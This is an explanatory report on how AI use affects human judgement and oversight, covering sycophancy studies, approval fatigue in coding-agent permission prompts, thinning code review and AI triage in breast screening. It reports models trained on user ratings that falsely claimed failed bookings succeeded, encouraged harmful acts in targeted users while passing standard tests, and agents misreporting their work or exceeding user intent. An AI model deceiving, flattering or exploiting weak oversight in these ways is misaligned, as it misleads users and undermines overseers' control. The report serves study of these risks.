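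Researchers who build AI have paid little attention to whether people keep and gain skills when they use it. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Such studies may appear in medical or psychology journals instead, as the colonoscopy studies did, but these don't cover the skills people need to supervise a coding agent.

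An organisation can run its own test. It would need about 820 unassisted examinations before introducing the AI and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, and more if results vary widely between doctors. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the first period, far too few to tell whether any one of them had got worse. The organisation has to collect the first set in advance, because nobody can reconstruct it once everyone is using the AI.

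## Checking whether AI use changes the judgement it depends on

A programmer can stay just as good at finding faults but become easier to please. Developers train AI systems partly on what people approve, so a system can raise its score either by doing better work or by changing what people approve, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

Suppose the programmer reviews 100 of her coding agent's plans, 20 of which have a serious flaw. She approves every sound plan and rejects 16 of the flawed ones. A year later her approval rate has risen from 84% to 96%, and there are two possible reasons:

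| | Flawed plans in 100 | Flawed plans she rejects | Approval rate | Flawed plans she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 16 | 84% | 4 |
| A year later, if the plans are better | 5 | 4 | 96% | 1 |
| A year later, if she checks less | 20 | 4 | 96% | 16 |

The usual way to find out whether the plans are good is to ask her, but this check relies on the same judgement that the agent may have changed. The problem also weakens the agent's incentive to defer to her, since her approval carries little information if the agent has shaped it.

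### The training loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this could get worse with each round of training. In the programmer's case it would go like this:

1. The agent writes a confident summary of its plan that is easy to skim and leaves out awkward details.
2. She sees nothing to object to, and looks less closely at the plan itself.
3. She approves more plans and rates the agent more highly.
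4. The developer counts her approvals as successes and trains the next version on them.
5. The next version writes more summaries of this kind, which give her even less reason to look closely.

This loop can form without anyone intending it, whenever the work people approve of differs from good work and AI systems are trained on that approval. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. The evidence covers its steps separately, mostly with different people and different models, and is much stronger for some steps than for others.

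### Which version of a person should count

Most methods of training AI to do what people want assume that their wants stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens if wants can change and the system can change them. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Leaving him alone is worth 0. If the system shows him one at each of $H$ steps, and each counts at the value he gives it at the time, the total is

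$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

This is positive if there are at least three steps. A system that maximises the total will therefore convert him and record him as satisfied.

The designers could count the opinion of a different version of Bob instead:

| Whose opinion counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step |
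| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every version of Bob, each of whom must prefer the result to no system at all | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings is closest to the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. They compare eight such objectives, and each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the harm comes later.

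The mathematics also can't show whether a change is for the worse. A child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones would produce the same numbers. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate before anyone can test for illegitimate ones.

### Training a model on its users' approval

In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, where the model acted as a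 therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from what they said about themselves, and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored normally on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

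The remedies they tried only partly worked. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to stop the harmful advice, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model talked users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

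The main weakness is that the users were simulated. The experimenters designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the results show how training on such ratings affects models, but not how many real people would rate this way. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about facts and code.

Something similar later happened in a public product, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users. The company said the update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

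*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited an AI to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often the AI took over the user's judgement. Developers who train on more than raw approval can therefore probably avoid the extremes that Williams and colleagues produced, but this preference model did not correct the problem.

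### What agreeable answers do to people

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 leading models by asking for advice on personal matters. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also took the user's side in 51% of 2,000 online forum disputes in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

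In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified. Compared with people who talked to the other version, those who talked to this one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work reports that this group also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

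This supports the step from agreeable answers to higher ratings, and because the experiment was randomised, the agreement caused the difference. But the other chatbot was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, and the experiment included neither a neutral chatbot nor a group without a chatbot. Part of the gap may have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, and part of the preference for the agreeable chatbot may have been dislike of one that kept finding fault.

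The experiment also measured a change of opinion, which is not necessarily a change for the worse. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so there was no independent verdict on who was right. In two other experiments, people imagined being the person whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the forum's verdict served as a benchmark. Those who read an agreeable answer moved further from that verdict than those who read a critical one. This is stronger evidence that agreeable answers worsen judgement, if one accepts the forum's verdict as the standard.

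### How often it happens in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe on three scales:

- *Reality distortion* is the risk that the user comes away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that neighbours are spying on her.
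- *Value judgement distortion* is the risk that Claude's moral verdicts replace her own, as when she asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the answer.
- *Action distortion* is the risk that she hands over decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner she is leaving.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

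These are ratings of risk. To find evidence of actual harm, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a regretted or uncharacteristic action in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say it didn't sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't come back to say so.

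The severe rates are also uncertain because the test of Claude's ratings was lenient. The ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of reality distortion.

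Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions, and to those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where the user had apparently adopted a moral verdict or taken an action that didn't fit their own values, and these conversations often included signs of regret. Training a model on these ratings would therefore discourage only the harm that users noticed and encourage the rest.

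The comparison doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the good ratings. People who want comfort may rate any answer generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging one. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. The loop would produce that trend, but so would a change in who gives ratings or users becoming more willing to confide in an AI system.

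### Reported thinking and measured judgement

The evidence is weakest for the step from agreeable answers to less scrutiny, because much of it is people's own reports of their thinking. The best-known example is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), in which Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with AI. The workers reported less critical thinking when they had more trust in AI to do a task, and more when they had more trust in their own ability.

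The survey can't separate three explanations for the link between trust in AI and less thinking, because each person described their own work at only one time. Trust may make people think less. People may also trust AI most with routine tasks that need little thought, in which case checking less is sensible. Or people who dislike checking may be readier to trust AI. The survey also didn't measure whether people who reported less thinking made more mistakes.

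People often misjudge their own accuracy. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months and gave them mathematical problems. On the hardest problem, 48% of the answers were correct, but the share of participants who believed they were right was about 35 percentage points higher. Each round had only 21 to 36 participants. There was also no group without AI, so the gap may have nothing to do with AI. It is still a good reason to measure people's accuracy as well as asking them about it.

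### Influence that helps

People have always formed their preferences with the help of others. A teacher who gets a bored pupil interested in chemistry has changed what the pupil wants, and a good therapist may do the same for a patient. If we accept this from people, it seems unfair to object to an AI system merely because its user ends up wanting something new.

Some evidence suggests that the source of an answer matters less than its content. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people answers written by an AI system but told some of them that a person had written theirs. Flattery had about the same effect on people's opinions and their willingness to make amends whether they were told it came from an AI system or a person.

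AI can also move people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that used facts to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This is the opposite of Bob's case, but a test that treated every change of opinion as damage would count it as a failure.

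The reply answers the view that AI influence is bad in itself, but it does less to answer the worry about the loop, which is about how developers choose the influence. A friend who flatters may lose the friendship when the advice turns out badly, while training on immediate ratings rewards a model before the outcome is known. One model also advises millions of people, so its bias can affect a whole population of raters, where a friend's would affect a few dozen people. Cheng and colleagues add that, by default, AI systems flatter far more than people do.

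### What an assessor can check

Asking users whether they are satisfied won't reveal the problem. An assessor needs measures that the system has had no chance to influence.

She can start by having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this partly because it leaves a record to audit. Over a year, she can use the record to see whether people's first judgements are moving towards the system's usual answers. She can also plant the same kinds of flaw in the system's output every few months. In the example at the start of this section, the programmer would still catch 80% of them if the plans had improved, but only 20% if she had stopped checking. As with lost skill, ruling out other causes requires a similar group that doesn't use the AI.

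Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether the system's style changes as its reviewers tire. Summaries that become more confident and easier to skim late in a long session would be a warning that the system is adapting to weak oversight.

Another check is to compare ratings with what happens later. A user may give a thumbs-up to a flight booking and find out at the airport that it doesn't exist. If highly rated answers turn out no better than the rest, or if the gap between ratings and outcomes grows with each new version, the developer is training on the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI system's personal advice, but doing so didn't improve their well-being. Where possible, the outcome should be a fact rather than a second opinion from the same user. Most of the Claude users who had adopted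 a false belief still held it, so asking them again would only have confirmed the first rating.

Average ratings and small samples can miss harm limited to a few users. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, an assessor who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 47% chance of seeing no severe case of reality distortion. She should therefore read extra conversations about relationships and health. She should also use real conversations, because Williams and colleagues' model behaved normally on standard test questions.

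The assessor can also check whether users' opinions are converging. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with an opinionated model's help produced texts that leaned towards its opinions, and two studies in which AI help made people's writing or ideas more alike. Convergence matters for oversight because raters who share a mistake can't correct each other. But people also converge when they learn the same fact, so the test is more informative on questions without a right answer. It is most informative if the assessor can give different groups models with different leanings and see whether each group's opinions move towards its model's.

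A system that flatters its users may not make their views converge. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to agree with each user's politics, however extreme, which would leave people as divided as before and more certain of their views. An assessor should therefore measure how sure people are as well as what they think, and check whether they can still state the case against their own view.

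## Checking whether human approval of AI agents gives real control

When an AI agent asks a programmer for approval, she may have no chance to use her good judgement. The request may leave out information she needs, she may have only seconds to review it, or her refusal may come too late to prevent the harm. To find out whether she is in control, an assessor has to follow a request from when it appears to what happens after she answers.

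### One request in an agent's run

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Suppose it has spent an hour moving customer records to a new database and now asks to delete the old table. The programmer sees the command and a sentence from the agent saying that the new database has replaced the table.

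To judge the request, she needs to know whether the command will run on the live database or a test copy, whether every record has arrived in the new table, whether there is a backup, and whether another program still reads the old table. The request includes none of this. She also can't simply trust the agent's explanation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own work.

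Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anyone approving the deletion would have had to check whose job it was, because the name looked about right.

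The agent waits for the programmer's answer, so the only pressure on her to hurry is that her own work is waiting too. If she refuses, the table stays, but the earlier steps aren't undone, including any that lost records during the copying. The agent's next proposal may be safer, or it may be just as harmful in a different way, which she would have to recognise again.

Being asked is therefore only one of three things that control requires. The share of harmful actions that her approval prevents is

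$$\text{share prevented} = a \times r \times s$$

where $a$ is the share of harmful actions for which the agent asks first, $r$ is the share of those requests that she refuses, and $s$ is the share of her refusals that actually prevent the harm. An agent that always asks has $a = 1$, but she still prevents nothing if she never refuses.

### Ten seconds or three minutes

Suppose the agent makes 200 requests a day. Reviewing them takes her about 33 minutes if she spends 10 seconds on each, but 10 hours if she spends three minutes on each, long enough to look at the database and find the backup.

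Two hundred requests a day is plausible, because Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to its prompts. Anthropic also reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Over a five-day week that is four hours a day, so 200 requests a day would mean one every 72 seconds on average.

She could instead glance at 190 requests and spend three minutes on each of the 10 that look risky, which would take about an hour. She has time for that, but she has to pick the right 10 from a glance. She would probably notice a request to delete a table, but she could miss a harmful request to cancel a job with a familiar name.

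An organisation can look for signs of this problem in its records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether their review time falls while their approval rate stays the same. If people typically answer in four seconds whatever the request, they aren't checking details such as whether backups exist. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful review, because the request may be sitting on the screen while the reviewer does something else.

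### What people approve

*Approval fatigue* occurs when people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could better agents or a change in which prompts users still see.

Many users had already reduced the number of approval prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

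In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers blocked 143 of the planted dangerous commands, or 13.6%. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, the agent asks about at most 75% of them. If users also refuse as often as the testers did, and every refusal works, a rough estimate is that approval prevents at most $0.75 \times 0.136$, or about 10%, of dangerous commands. Real users may do better because they know their own projects and have something to lose, or worse because real dangers are often less obvious than the planted ones.

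Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor results. They did worse as sessions went on, but they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions would not have fixed most of the problem. Some of the later decline may not be due to fatigue, since the testers who got through the most prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers also added little to the automatic classifier that Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those.

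But people may have more to contribute in real work, where the classifier is weaker. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, an early version of the classifier let through 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user reviewing the action would know whether she had agreed. Anthropic accepts that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

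Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These figures are more useful than an approval rate because they measure outcomes. However, users chose which mode to work in, a model graded the harm, and the safety systems may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

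### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approving an agent's actions makes people less able to judge them. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and contains no experiment of its own.

The argument begins with the programmer, who wants her records moved but also has to authorise actions, check the results and foresee side effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick habits and approves one request after another. Because she does less of the work herself, she loses track of the project's state and eventually loses some of the skill she would need to judge it, which leaves her least able to step in when the agent most needs correcting.

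The evidence for these steps is uneven. As evidence on the effect of having several jobs, Mitchell and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and others' study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers often took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People with a deadline might well take such shortcuts, but a full-time reviewer might take them too. Researchers could test whether having several jobs makes a difference by giving the same agent runs to users and to reviewers who gain nothing from seeing the work finished.

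Anthropic's test provides some direct evidence of approval fatigue, at least within a session. The test can't show whether the testers were alert again the next morning. If they were, breaks might be enough to deal with the fatigue, but a lasting decline would need other measures too.

The evidence that developers lose awareness when they use coding agents comes largely from their own reports. Some describe the work as stultifying, and Dhanorkar and others found that developers grew distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to fix. This fits the older finding that pilots who rely on automation get worse at keeping track of the situation, although pilots, unlike most programmers, have instruments designed to help them do so.

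The evidence doesn't fully support the claim about lost skill. The studies of students, programmers and endoscopists covered people who used AI to do part of a task, and found clearer harm to learners than to experts. None separated the effects of overseeing an AI system from those of handing work over to it. If the harm comes from handing over work, a developer who supervises agents in the morning and writes her own code in the afternoon might lose very little skill.

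Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect that adapting will be harder, but they don't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

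Another objection is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will never be completely reliable. That is probably true, but an agent that fails a tenth as often does less harm even if its overseer is no more careful. However, the overseer will also see fewer failures, so she will have less reason to keep checking.

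### What happened to code review at one company

The best evidence that agents produce more than people can check comes from a later stage, when colleagues review finished code. Developers submit a change as a *pull request*, which others can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI.

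Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. In total, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

Human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Human review | At first, per 100 pull requests | At the end, per 100 | At the end, for every 100 at first |
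|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 21 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 47 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 32 | 99 |

The last column, which allows for the growth in volume, shows that people commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures don't show that tired reviewers stopped caring. Towards the end of the study, managers chose to have people read less by sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers also didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging.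 An approval without a comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers added to the shared code, fell from 91% to 85%, a change He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share left out therefore grew from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or developers may have abandoned more drafts that had taken them little effort. Even a stable merge rate would not measure quality, because the rate stays high when reviewers approve everything.

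The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change is more informative, and it fell slightly. If weaker review had let through many more serious faults, developers would probably have had to reverse more changes, so the fall is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem with it, and fewer people were now reading the code. The measure also misses faults that surface months later and code that has become hard to maintain.

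Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is some reassurance, but the comparison can't link a fix to the change that made it necessary.

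None of these measures shows how many faults a reviewer would catch. To measure that, the company could plant known faults in pull requests, or have experts re-read a sample of those that people approved without comment. The company also had many new projects and no spending limits, which favoured AI, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

Public projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations' AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results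 by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Much of the difference between this group and everyone else therefore predates the agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code had their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Their changes may have been small and safe, but these contributors are also less likely to notice what an agent has broken.

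### Stepping in instead of approving

A person who stops approving each action individually may supervise an AI agent better. Ten three-minute interventions take about as long as 200 ten-second glances, but each one leaves enough time to look at the database. This may explain why experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand than new users but interrupt the agent more often.

Anthropic sees this pattern as a change in how people supervise, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic adds that the product asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may only reflect users adjusting the settings to their taste. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could be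 because the agents improved or because people watched less.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. New users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it than users who have switched off approval requests and can only interrupt. Counting interruptions also doesn't show whether they came at the right moment or how many harmful actions nobody stopped. A fair test would plant the same harmful step in both groups' sessions and count how often each group prevented the damage.

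Stepping in also works only if there is time. The programmer can interrupt an agent that is editing the wrong file and restore the old version. But if the agent can delete a table in one second, she can prevent it only if the agent needs her approval first, and $s$ is close to zero for anyone who only watches.

### Approval and blame

Similar doubts arose about older systems that only gave advice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

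Green argued that people could not reliably do what these policies asked of them. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode advice to release defendants, which mostly meant locking more people up.

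This last point is too strong as a general rule. People who are less accurate than an AI system on average can still be right where it is wrong. The crowd workers, when they had no AI help, did this on about an eighth of the safety questions. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Each arrangement has to be tested to see whether people can oversee the system, and Green wanted agencies to produce such evidence and submit it for public approval before using an algorithm.

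His other argument, which applies more directly to agents, is that requiring a person to approve each decision can make a bad system seem acceptable, and that it moves the blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation.

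The detective could have investigated more thoroughly, but he hadn't chosen the system. A programmer with 72 seconds for each request is in a similar position. If she approves deleting a table and it was the only copy, her approval will be in the log.

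## Measures that keep the dependence safe

When a programmer has 72 seconds for each request, her employer can send her fewer requests, change what she sees before she answers, keep her in practice, and test whether she still catches errors. Just telling her to be careful won't work. Of the four measures, researchers have tested only the first in large trials, and those trials were in breast screening.

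### Deciding which cases go to a person

A *deferral rule* determines which cases an AI system decides and which it leaves to a person. For a given case, let $q_{AI}$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $q_H$ the chance that the person is wrong, $L$ the harm an error would do and $c$ the cost of her time. Sending her the case is worthwhile if

$$(q_{AI} - q_H)\,L > c$$

Nobody knows either chance for a single case, so designers usually use the AI's confidence or risk score instead and set a threshold, as Google DeepMind did with its fact-checker.

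AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an early test of such a rule on stored mammograms (breast X-rays). The AI alone found 84.6% of cancers, and the average radiologist found 87.2%. When the AI cleared the scans it rated as normal and helped radiologists with the rest, the two together found 89.8%, with fewer false alarms than either alone. Because the test used stored scans, it can't show how radiologists behave in a working clinic.

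### The MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI-supported method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a scan by itself.

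An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why the second reader's time went to the highest scores:

| AI score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that speed, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among low-scoring scans. Finding one among the scans that scored 10 took a little over half an hour of reading, even with two readers.

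*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
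|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20%, the largest increase the researchers would accept. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met the trial's standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

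The extra detection may also help patients less than it seems. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the rest would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

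Lång and colleagues deliberately used the AI's influence on radiologists, expecting a high score to make them more willing to recall a woman and a low score to make them less willing. Because false alarms did not increase, they concluded that automation bias had done no apparent harm. But a low score could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer, which would not show up as a false alarm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are better evidence of missed cancers, and the results for them are reassuring.

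The MASAI trial took place at one centre with one AI system and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience. It did not test how well they read scans without AI afterwards, and Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on AI too much once they believe it is safe. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* finds that the accuracy of such systems varies too much between studies for a new programme to assume the average will apply to it. The supplier had designed the scoring scale so that about 10% of scans would score 10, but only about 7% did in the trial. A hospital that copies the threshold without checking it locally may send its radiologists too many scans or too few.

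### Leaving low-risk scans unread

A hospital could save more time by letting the AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this approach on 31,301 women in Spain. Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women.

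The AI method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's limit. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For each additional cancer found, about six more women without cancer had to come back for tests.

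This kind of rule fails when the AI is confident and wrong, because nobody looks at the case. Radiologists could check a random sample of the cleared scans, but that works badly when errors are rare. A 5% sample of MASAI's lowest-scoring scans would have contained about 1,500 scans and, on average, less than one of the cancers that radiologists found. The hospital would have to track interval cancers instead, which takes about two years. Murphy, *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, reports that the Spanish researchers call for automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before hospitals adopt the method.

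Some information also never reaches the AI. In MASAI, about a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were based on symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A deferral rule must let such information override the score.

### Changing what people see, and when

Once a case reaches a person, the next measure is to make her think about it before she accepts the AI's answer. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. The simplest version makes her record her own answer first. Others delay the AI's advice or show it only when she asks for it.

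Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and others as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. The study compared these three versions with ordinary AI advice and explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

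Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users' dislike of the step is a difficulty for their own proposals. A supplier that judges its product by user ratings has a reason to remove the step, and an employee under time pressure may type anything into the box to get past it.

Answering first can also make people stick to a wrong answer, as the ECG readers often did. It is therefore better suited to people whose job is to catch an AI system's errors than to people who are much less accurate than the system and mainly need its help.

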